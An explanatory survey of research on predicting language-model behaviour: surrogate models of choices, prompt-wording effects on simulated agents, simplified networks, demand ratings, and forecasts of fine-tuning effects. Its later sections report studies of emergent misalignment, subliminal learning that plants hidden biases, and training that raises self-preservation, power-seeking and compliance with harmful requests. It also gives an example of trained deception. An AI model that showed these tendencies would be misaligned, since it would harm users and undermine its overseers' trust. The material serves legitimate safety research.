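In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted surrogates to language models' choices between two options. In some problems, a model had to pick the drug that would most improve patients' health over five years. Each drug was graded low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other problems involved public policies or software, also described by four attributes. Each option was better than its rival on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

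The researchers tested four families of models, each in two settings with different amounts of reasoning. For each set of problems and each model setting, they fitted a surrogate to the model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. They presented each problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and which option came first. The model answered each version three times.

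The surrogate codes low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. For each attribute, d is option A's grade minus option B's. If p is the probability that the model chooses A, then

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

The weights β₁ to β₄ measure how much each attribute matters, and β₀ allows for a general preference for option A. In the surrogate for Qwen3-14B's choices between policies, effectiveness had 39.9 per cent of the total weight. The table applies that surrogate's weight shares to an invented pair of policies.

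| Attribute | Weight share | Policy A | Policy B | d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.399 | high | low | 2 | +0.798 |
| Compliance | 0.223 | low | medium | −1 | −0.223 |
| Safety | 0.216 | medium | high | −1 | −0.216 |
| Implementation ease | 0.162 | low | medium | −1 | −0.162 |

The contributions add up to +0.197, so if β₀ is close to 0, the surrogate predicts policy A. Effectiveness is the decisive attribute because it contributes most to the predicted choice. A rule that counted the attributes on which each policy is better would pick B by three to one, and so would a rule that weighted every attribute equally. The weight shares determine which option the surrogate predicts, but not how often the model would choose it. If the actual weights were five times these shares, the log-odds would be 0.985, and the model would choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

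Across all three sets of problems, the surrogates correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on the held-out problems. Equal weights correctly predicted 69.2 per cent, and counting the better attributes 63.4 per cent.

The models' inconsistency limits how high this figure can go. Each problem was repeated twelve times, and two answers to the same problem agreed only 73.3 per cent of the time on average. If ten of the twelve answers are the same, a random pair agrees about 70 per cent of the time. A rule that gives one answer per problem could therefore match only about 85 per cent of the choices, and the surrogates came fairly close to that.

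Freedman and Toni also tried more flexible rules. One was close to a lookup table, with a separate estimate for each combination of differences, and it raised agreement only from 80.4 to 80.6 per cent. As distinguished earlier, errors can come from missing information or from the wrong form, and the additive form seems to have caused very few of them here.

The models' stated reasons were less reliable. The attribute a model named matched the surrogate's decisive attribute in 61.0 per cent of cases. Some mismatches mean little, because two attributes may contribute almost equally. Freedman and Toni compared the stated reason with the attribute that best supported the model's actual choice. The two differed in 42.0 per cent of the closest cases but only 11.0 per cent of the clearest.

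A mismatch could also mean that the surrogate is wrong and the model's report is right. The researchers checked this in three of their settings by removing attributes from the problem. In 314 cases where the surrogate and the report differed, removing the surrogate's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute given in the report. The surrogate therefore identified the more influential attribute more often, but removing its attribute left the choice unchanged in 40.8 per cent of cases.

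These conditions were unusually favourable to a surrogate because the options contained only the four attributes the designers had supplied. A real description of a drug might also include its name, its manufacturer and the tone of the leaflet, any of which could affect a model's choice. The held-out problems also came from the same source as the problems used for fitting. Since Freedman and Toni fitted a new surrogate for each set of problems, their results don't show whether weights learned from choices between policies would predict choices between drugs.

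### The same state in different words

A list of attributes also leaves out how the prompt presents them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, measured how much this can matter. In their simulation, 17 agents move around a circle, and a language model decides each agent's moves. At every step, the model reads a description of where the other agents are relative to the agent it is moving, and answers "advance", "stay" or "retard" (move back). It has no memory of earlier steps and is not told to bring the agents together.

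The researchers described the other agents' positions in three ways. One used six numbers to summarise the broad pattern. The other two were histograms that divided the circle into 24 bins and gave the share of agents in each. Both histograms contained the same 24 shares, but one labelled each bin by its centre and the other by its two edges.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the agents gathered in all six runs under the summary and in none under either histogram, at both of the step sizes where advancing moved an agent forwards. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at the larger of those step sizes, the agents instead gathered in all six runs under each histogram and in none under the summary.

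These runs don't isolate the effect of the description, because the agents' moves change what they read next. Ezaki and colleagues therefore took 48 states from the GPT runs and showed GPT each one in all three descriptions, collecting 32 answers per state and description. They measured how far apart two sets of answers were by

distance = ½ × (|difference in P(advance)| + |difference in P(stay)| + |difference in P(retard)|)

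This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both. For example, if the probabilities of advancing, staying and moving back are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under one description and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under another, the distance is 0.3.

The average distance between answers to the two histograms was 0.290. When the researchers asked about the same state in the same description in two batches, the average distance was 0.092, so chance variation doesn't explain the difference. Claude and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also changed their answers when the description changed.

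The effect also appeared when the numbers were identical. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT the six-number summary as a table instead of a list, the average distance was 0.145, compared with 0.069 for repeated batches. Most of this came from a minority of states, and the measured distance was zero in 27 of the 48. Adding irrelevant text to the original list produced a larger average distance of 0.414.

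A surrogate whose only features are the other agents' positions is incomplete, even if the prompt describes nothing else in the simulation, because the wording of that description can also affect what the agent does. An analyst can add the wording as a feature or fit a separate surrogate for each wording, but neither helps when somebody rewrites the prompt in a new way. An engineer who switches the description from a list to a table may not think of this as changing the agent.

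### When agents produce their own cases

One run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model, and a good surrogate would replace most of them. Ezaki and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate for each description of the state, to predict the probabilities of the three actions from numerical features of the other agents' positions. The surrogate for the summary used 15 features, including the number of agents, the strength of the main cluster and how evenly the agents were split between opposite sides of the circle. The two surrogates for the histograms also used the 24 shares.

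The researchers fitted the surrogates to GPT's answers about states they had constructed, such as a single cluster at various angles or two opposite groups. When they held out data, they kept repeated measurements of the same state together. All three surrogates met the standards the researchers had set in advance for predicting answers to held-out constructed states. For example, the two surrogates for the histograms did better than a baseline that used only the number of other agents.

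But a surrogate that replaces the model in a simulation has to handle the states that agents create by moving. Before running a simulation, the researchers checked whether the fitting data covered these states. For each state, they looked for similar constructed states and checked whether the model's answers to those were consistent.

The surrogates for the two histograms failed this check. For the version with bin centres, none of the 36 states examined had adequate support. In many of them GPT mostly stayed still, although it had usually moved in the most similar constructed states. For the version with bin edges, every state had an exact match in the fitting data, but the model's answers to the closest states often disagreed, and only 5.3 per cent of 1,430 states had adequate support. The cause could be a missing feature, too few answers per state or a change in the model behind the service,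 and the data can't show which. Ezaki and colleagues stopped work on both surrogates at this point, so their performance in a full simulation is unknown.

The surrogate for the summary failed in a more specific way, by overestimating how often GPT would stay in a set of 30 states that agents had produced. GPT never chose to stay in these states, but the surrogate gave staying an average probability of 13 per cent. The surrogate did correctly predict staying when the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides. GPT mostly stayed still in that case, but became active when one group held 52 per cent of the agents and the other 48.

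The researchers split the surrogate into two predictors. When the two sides are nearly balanced and there is almost no overall direction, the surrogate uses a predictor fitted for states where the model tends to stay. Otherwise, it uses one that relies on only the six most similar examples. Balance and overall direction were already among the original 15 features, so improving the surrogate required a better rule but no new information. On the 30 states, the predicted probability of staying fell to about 3 per cent.

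The researchers had designed this revision to correct a known error, so success on those states was weak evidence. They froze the new version and compared it with 44 new runs of the language model, which used new step sizes and either 9 or 17 agents. On scales from 0 to 1, its average error was lower than the old version's by 0.057 for how often agents moved and by 0.013 for how closely they gathered, though it didn't improve in every condition.

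This kind of shift is hard to avoid when a model's actions affect its later inputs. Even a large, varied held-out set of constructed states can leave out the states that the agents reach. The surrogate's mistakes can also add up, because a wrong move changes the next state it predicts from.

### Simplifying a bracket-matching network

An older experiment shows that errors on new cases can go in either direction. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on sequences of brackets such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which closing bracket came next when its opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

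To do this, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does so in an attention layer, which computes a list of numbers for the current position and one for each earlier position. The more closely an earlier position's list matches the current position's, the more the current position draws on that earlier position.

The researchers simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions along which the lists varied most in a sample of training sequences. Researchers often do this to make a network's workings easier to plot and describe. The team then put the simplified lists back into the network and compared its predictions with those of the original. The simplified lists are a surrogate for an internal step, and their features come from the activations rather than from a set that people chose in advance.

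The simplified network, reduced to four dimensions, made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. A structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types. On structures absent from training, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different predictions. Anyone who judged the original by the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

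Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplification kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer ones. Coarse features are often enough for familiar structures. The method keeps whatever varies most across the sample, so it can lose a feature that varies little there but may be essential for an unfamiliar structure.

The researchers' other simplification, which needed no sample, made the layer put all its attention on the earlier bracket with the best match. The original layer spreads its attention over several earlier brackets, though most of it usually goes to one. The simplified version agreed closely with the original on familiar and new structures, but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training. The original got about 75 per cent of those deeper cases right, and the simplified version did slightly better.

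That improvement makes the simplified network a worse surrogate for the original. A person would describe the correct method as "find the most recent open bracket", and the simplification moves the network closer to that method. The original sometimes matched the right bracket but still made the wrong prediction, because it also attended to other brackets. A person who explained the original by the correct method would therefore expect it to succeed in cases where it fails.

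The researchers found a similar pattern in somewhat larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The match did not clearly worsen on Java code with deeper nesting, which would have been hard to predict from the bracket experiment. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single component reduced agreement on these names to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

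### Predicting success from rated demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for human-chosen features. They scored each question on 18 scales that measure what it demands, and used the scores to predict whether a language model would answer it correctly. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate score for unguessability gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75 per cent for a question with four options.

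The 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Each has written instructions with three example questions for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels those people agreed on.

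These ratings also give a simple explanation of what a model can do. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this level was 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

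For the main predictions, Zhou and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to each of 15 language models. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and the unguessability score. They compared it with two predictors that used the wording of the questions instead. One was a random forest that used the average of standard numerical vectors for the words. The other was a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to predict success directly from the text.

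They tested all three predictors on held-out questions from tasks used in the fitting, then on tasks left out of it entirely. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

| Test questions | Rated demands | Word vectors | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

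On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were only as good as the fine-tuned model, but they did better on new tasks, where their performance fell the least. When the researchers left out entire benchmarks, the AUROC for the demand ratings fell to 0.75, and the AUROCs for both alternatives fell much more.

Demand ratings also gave more accurate probabilities than the fine-tuned model did. The researchers grouped questions by predicted chance of success and measured the average gap between prediction and outcome. With demand ratings, this gap was 0.011 on familiar tasks, 0.022 on new tasks and about 0.04 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model's gap was 0.043 on familiar tasks and 0.075 on new ones. Accurate probabilities matter to anyone deciding whether a model is reliable enough for a job, and AUROC doesn't measure that accuracy because it depends only on how the predictions rank the questions.

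### Why the ratings held up

Zhou and colleagues argue that the demand scales apply to a wide variety of tasks, so a predictor that uses them is less likely to rely on clues that work in only a few. For instance, questions that mention molecules may usually be hard in one benchmark, so a predictor based on wording can learn to associate "molecule" with failure. That association doesn't help with law questions and is misleading on easy chemistry questions. A high rating for logical reasoning, by contrast, means much the same in both subjects.

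Higher demands also tend to affect success in the same direction. Most of the scales correlate negatively with success, so a question that demands more is usually harder, whatever its subject. Most words have no such consistent effect. A rule based on demands can therefore make a sensible guess about an unfamiliar combination of ratings. In the XOR example, by contrast, the effect of colour reversed when the date changed.

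The researchers chose the features using knowledge of AI models as well as of people. They included how unusual a question is, which a list based only on human psychology might have left out, because a language model may have seen a common question and its answer during training. They added length because combining many easy steps can make a test harder, and unguessability because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. They expected these three features to account for an important part of the predictions. Half a dozen of the 19 features predicted about as well as the full set, so the advantage doesn't depend on having a complete list of mental abilities.

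Correctness is also unusually well suited to prediction from human-chosen features. People wrote the questions and decided which answers were right, so human ideas about difficulty were likely to be relevant. The scales predict whether a model will fail, but not which wrong answer it will give. They also wouldn't help predict whether a self-driving car will swerve, because that choice has no answer key and the decisive feature may be the pedestrians' sex.

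Another possible reason is that GPT-4o did the rating. It is a much stronger model than the one the researchers fine-tuned as a rival, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-4o's greater ability rather than from better features. Its ratings might also reflect what is difficult for language models in ways that the written instructions don't mention. GPT-4o was the easiest of the 15 models to predict from its own ratings, but this is weak evidence of such an effect because it was also the easiest to predict from word vectors, which don't involve GPT-4o. Repeating the predictions with human ratings, or having GPT-4o predict success without the scales, would test these possibilities directly.

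Both rivals also predicted a model's success from the text of the question, without access to that model's activations, so they were not the strongest use of learned features. The comparison shows that these human-chosen features generalised better than those two sets of learned ones, but not whether they would beat a good probe of the activations.

The ratings predicted less well on new benchmarks, especially for models trained to reason at length before answering. The AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for those models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the fitting data, which covered some combinations of demands poorly and contained too few questions that were hard for the best models. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers expect that better coverage of the range of demands would make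 predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this. Newer models are much stronger than o1, so it is now harder to find enough questions that they fail.

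## Predicting the effects of training from trait words

Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings predict which questions a model will answer correctly while its weights stay fixed. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model needs to predict what else the training will change. People often start by choosing a trait word that describes the training examples. If the examples show an assistant cooperating, they expect the model to become more cooperative and probably kinder too, since cooperative people tend to be kind. Several experiments since 2025 have produced results that this reasoning would not have predicted.

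### Unexpected effects of narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked them about things other than code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour of many kinds.

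Somebody who described the data as "insecure code" would have expected more insecure code, and perhaps carelessness in other technical work. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Nobody could predict this difference from a description of the code alone. "Harms the user without saying so" would have been a better description, because it fits only the original dataset. People could have described the data this way, but many other descriptions were also accurate.

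*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), describes a later experiment in which Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. People given the description "uses old names for birds" would have expected old names for other animals at most. "Speaks from the nineteenth century" seems an obvious description of the training examples once the result is known, but "enjoys the history of ornithology" fits them equally well, and someone with that interest would still give the current number of states.

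Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, generates data that don't mention it, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquires the same trait. A person reading the numbers would have predicted no change, and choosing trait words more carefully would not have helped them predict it.

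Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied datasets of this kind in *From Data to Behavior*. People and language models had screened the examples to remove anything related to the target. After fine-tuning on one of these datasets, a model still named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader in 98.4 per cent of answers, up from 9.4 per cent. Neither a keyword search nor a check by GPT-4o found any sign of the bias. One explanation of subliminal learning is that teacher and student have similar weights, so imitating the teacher's outputs makes the student more like the teacher in other ways too. But Wang and colleagues note that others have found the effect between different models, which this explanation doesn't easily cover.

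### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues argue that human ideas about character are a good guide to many of the effects of training. A language model first learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. To do this well, it has to learn how each kind of character, or persona, tends to behave. According to the persona selection model, later training mostly selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

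People should therefore predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, because training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who secretly adds security flaws to a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

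The theory also explains why the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear when the user in each training example asks for insecure code. In that context, writing it is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. Training on plain statements can also change how a model behaves. A model trained on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so itself when told to reply as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin answering in German.

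Supporting evidence also comes from inside networks. Marks and colleagues describe a study by Miles Wang and others, who found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a few directions in a model's activations that exist before any fine-tuning and are common to harmful training on four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to 0, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model had already learned, though a direction that produces misbehaviour needn't represent a character.

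Subliminal learning is harder for the theory to explain. As far as anyone can tell, a fondness for pandas doesn't change the lists of numbers people write. The numbers may contain traces of the teacher model that only a neural network can detect, in which case thinking about human character won't help predict the result.

### Objections and rival explanations

In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught rather than malicious. If the fine-tuned models had stayed well behaved, the theory's supporters could have cited this fact and claimed a success. The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

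One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples add an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The reader answered that programmers often do this just to get rid of error messages. The author also pointed out that malicious answers remain quite rare after this training, and that the theory predicts only that they become more common.

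The theory predicts the direction of the effect. To predict its size, people also need to estimate the model's initial odds and how much more likely one kind of programmer is than another to write the training code. Suppose the initial odds are 1,000 to 1 for a careless programmer over a malicious one, and a malicious one is 20 times as likely to write the code. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 50 to 1, so the probability of malice rises from 0.1 to about 2 per cent. If a malicious programmer were only 1.1 times as likely to write the code, the change would be too small to notice. Marks and colleagues consider the strict claim that fine-tuning only updates probabilities too strong for the evidence.

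The training examples are also equally consistent with a character who is malicious everywhere and one who is malicious only when writing code, since both would write the same code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes later work by researchers who argue that networks favour the broad solution because it is more stable and fits the data with less error. If they are right, how broadly the malice spreads depends partly on how networks learn, which we can't work out from knowledge of human character.

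Some model behaviour doesn't resemble any persona. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because people can blame limited ability for any behaviour that doesn't fit.

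Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they give an example of how a model could deceive without portraying a deceptive character. In the example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. An observer could call either result dishonest, but the two could generalise differently. The lying Alice might lie about other subjects, while the switch to Bob might make the model ignorant of other recent events. *The persona selection model* ends with open questions, including what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning the theory rules out.

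*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes an explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't involve personas, in which narrow fine-tuning weakens the effects of a model's earlier safety training. The security-course experiment is evidence against this as a complete explanation, because training on nearly identical code should have weakened the safety training about as much. But weakened safety training and personas could both contribute.

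*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations are based on different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful actions. A forecaster who calls both kinds of model "evil" will miss this difference.

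### Measuring spillover between 24 traits

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of trait words. The researchers chose 24 traits from psychology and AI safety, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured how the others changed. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

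The researchers used four methods to strengthen a trait:

- a system prompt, which is an instruction that comes before the conversation
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own answers for showing the trait

Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. Hunter and colleagues converted each score s into

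ln[(s + 0.5) ÷ (100.5 − s)]

This stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 90 adds 2.15, and a rise from 90 to 99 adds another 2.04. They averaged these values over the test questions for a trait and divided by their standard deviation. Spillover from trait A to trait B is then

S(A → B) = score for B after strengthening A − score for B before

The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the method did not raise its target trait by at least 0.2. In the rest, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target.

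They then compared ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured spillover across all pairs of different traits.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the model for other traits | 0.58 |
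| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Human personality correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Other models were the best guide to the effects of training, and a system prompt was a fairly good guide that needs no training. Claude made its predictions from the trait definitions, the test questions and the scoring instructions, without seeing any results. Hunter and colleagues gave it various theories to reason from, including the persona selection model, but none was clearly better than letting it use its own judgement.

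The method in the third row of the table ignores what the trained trait is. For example, it predicts the effect of cooperation training on self-preservation by averaging the effects on self-preservation of training for all the other traits. It did much better than predictions from Claude or human psychology. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the average uses measurements from the same model, which Claude didn't have. But the result shows that much of what happens to a trait in fine-tuning has little to do with the trait developers are trying to change.

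Hunter and colleagues call this common change "drift". It made Qwen3.5-9B claim to be sentient more often, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. Across the 24 traits, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base version. At least for this model, this fits the proposal in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that further training partly undoes earlier training.

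The figure of 0.71 also needs careful interpretation, because the other models had trained on the same example answers, mostly written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models may have learned from the tone, length and confidence of these answers as well as from a trait such as cooperation. A dataset's trait word also doesn't specify which model wrote the answers, though this may affect the result of training. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers by other models that didn't target a particular trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that had written the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, though the correlation of 0.38 for Nemotron was no better than chance.

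A trait word also gives the same prediction for every training method, but reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning produced only moderately similar spillover. The best predictor of the spillover from reinforcement learning was again reinforcement learning on other models, with a correlation of 0.63. For reinforcement learning too, measuring in the opposite direction worked much better, with a correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.18.

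Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so chance affects the individual figures. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored a sample of 1,200 answers and largely agreed with the first.

### Where human psychology pointed the wrong way

Psychologists have measured how strongly many traits go together in people. Narcissistic people, for example, tend to score low on honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity with a lack of greed. Hunter and colleagues matched the models' traits to human ones and listed the correlations they expected to carry over. Claude Opus 5.5 used this list to place each trait on six dimensions, such as empathy and rule-following, and predicted large spillover between traits with similar positions. The correlation of 0.32 therefore reflects Claude's application of human psychology, not a complete table of human measurements.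 The correlation was 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence.

Human psychology was a useful predictor. The three models' spillover patterns correlated with one another at only 0.69, so it captured roughly half of what was predictable from one model to the next. But some of its predictions were far off. The table shows predicted and measured changes, averaged over the three models.

| Trained trait | Measured trait | Predicted change | Measured change |
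|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty-humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | about 0 | −2.2 |
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | increase | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Care for the user | increase | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | decrease | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | decrease | +0.62 |

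The first two rows show a basic difficulty with using correlations. A correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, but the effect of training isn't. Training for honesty-humility made the models less narcissistic, while training for narcissism hardly affected honesty-humility. Similarly, training for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking or narcissism barely made the models more spiteful.

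The effects of cooperation training went against the human pattern in almost every case. Drift may partly explain this, since training Qwen3.5-9B for other traits also raised its compliance with harmful requests, by 0.56 on average, and lowered its care for the user by 0.99. The word "cooperation" may also be misleading, because a cooperative person considers other people's interests, while an assistant might learn from examples of cooperation to go along with whatever the user wants.

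Other apparently harmless training had worrying effects. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training for rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57. Effects on self-preservation were among those predicted least accurately from human psychology, perhaps because people's wish to stay alive has no close counterpart in a chatbot. Predictions were much more accurate for narcissism and power-seeking.

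Hunter and colleagues also found three groups of traits that rose and fell together across their runs. These groups accounted for about half of the variation and appeared in all three models. One combined narcissism and power-seeking with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cooperation was in the same group as honesty-humility and rule-based ethics, but in a different group from agreeableness and care for the user.

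On Boyd's account of kinds, these groups support predictions only if some mechanism holds them together. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers looked for six such groups in the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base, and only the one for empathy showed up more clearly than chance would produce. Training for different traits shifted the activations, and all 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly the same way, even those for seemingly opposite traits. This was largely because of drift.

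Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right about the general direction but far from complete, and that it doesn't explain why the training method matters. A defender could reply that the theory's predictions should be based on what character would write the actual training answers, which contain many clues besides the intended trait. That would explain why some predictions from trait words failed, but a developer would then have to read the answers closely and guess which clues will affect the model.

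### Forecasting misbehaviour from the training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters who could read the training data. Each question in their *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark names a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will clearly increase that misbehaviour. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

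The researchers gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning. Each question had four options, one of them bad. An increase in bad answers counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than harmless datasets usually caused in the same model. This rule removes much of the drift that made Hunter and colleagues' results hard to interpret.

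The researchers developed their forecasting method on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets they hadn't used to fit it. Misbehaviour clearly increased in 22 per cent of the 426 test cases. When the researchers asked 17 leading language models directly for forecasts, the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour had an AUROC of 0.448.

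Results from other models also improved these predictions. Three forecasters had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64 without such results, and 0.72 to 0.76 when given results from weaker models trained on the same dataset. Most of the improvement came from the first result they were given.

Chen and colleagues' own method did better without any results for the dataset in question. It combines four signals:

- R, how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
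- C, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this misbehaviour
- M, the highest such score that the dataset gets for any of the 16 kinds
- P, how often the model already misbehaves in this way

One language model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another uses the report to give the scores for C and M. A logistic regression, fitted to 2,336 earlier outcomes, then converts the signals into a probability p:

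log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96R − 0.50C + 2.40M − 0.19P

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, p is 12 per cent. If C and M are both one standard deviation higher, p is 48 per cent. The method's AUROC was 0.801 and stayed close to that when the researchers divided the models and datasets in other ways.

C and M had a correlation of 0.97, so the regression could hardly separate their effects, and leaving C out made no real difference to the forecasts. The negative weight on C therefore doesn't mean that pushing a model towards deception makes it less deceptive. The high correlation also shows that the scoring model gave a dataset nearly the same score for each kind of misbehaviour. The scores measured how bad the data were overall and contained little information about which kind of misbehaviour to expect.

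Past results supplied that missing information. For any one dataset, R alone ranked the kinds of misbehaviour well, with an AUROC of 0.824, and adding scores for the data's content to R and P gave no improvement. When datasets were compared for one kind of misbehaviour, R was the same for every dataset and so scored exactly 0.5, while the full method scored 0.79. Scoring a dataset's content can therefore help a developer decide whether it is safe, but the developer needs results from earlier fine-tuning runs to judge which kinds of misbehaviour are likely.

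Chen and colleagues also gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had forecast poorly without them. Its AUROC rose to 0.785, almost as high as the regression's. Most of the gain in ranking therefore came from having the right signals. But the regression's probabilities were much more accurate. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome was 0.134 for the regression and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Always forecasting 22 per cent would have given about 0.17.

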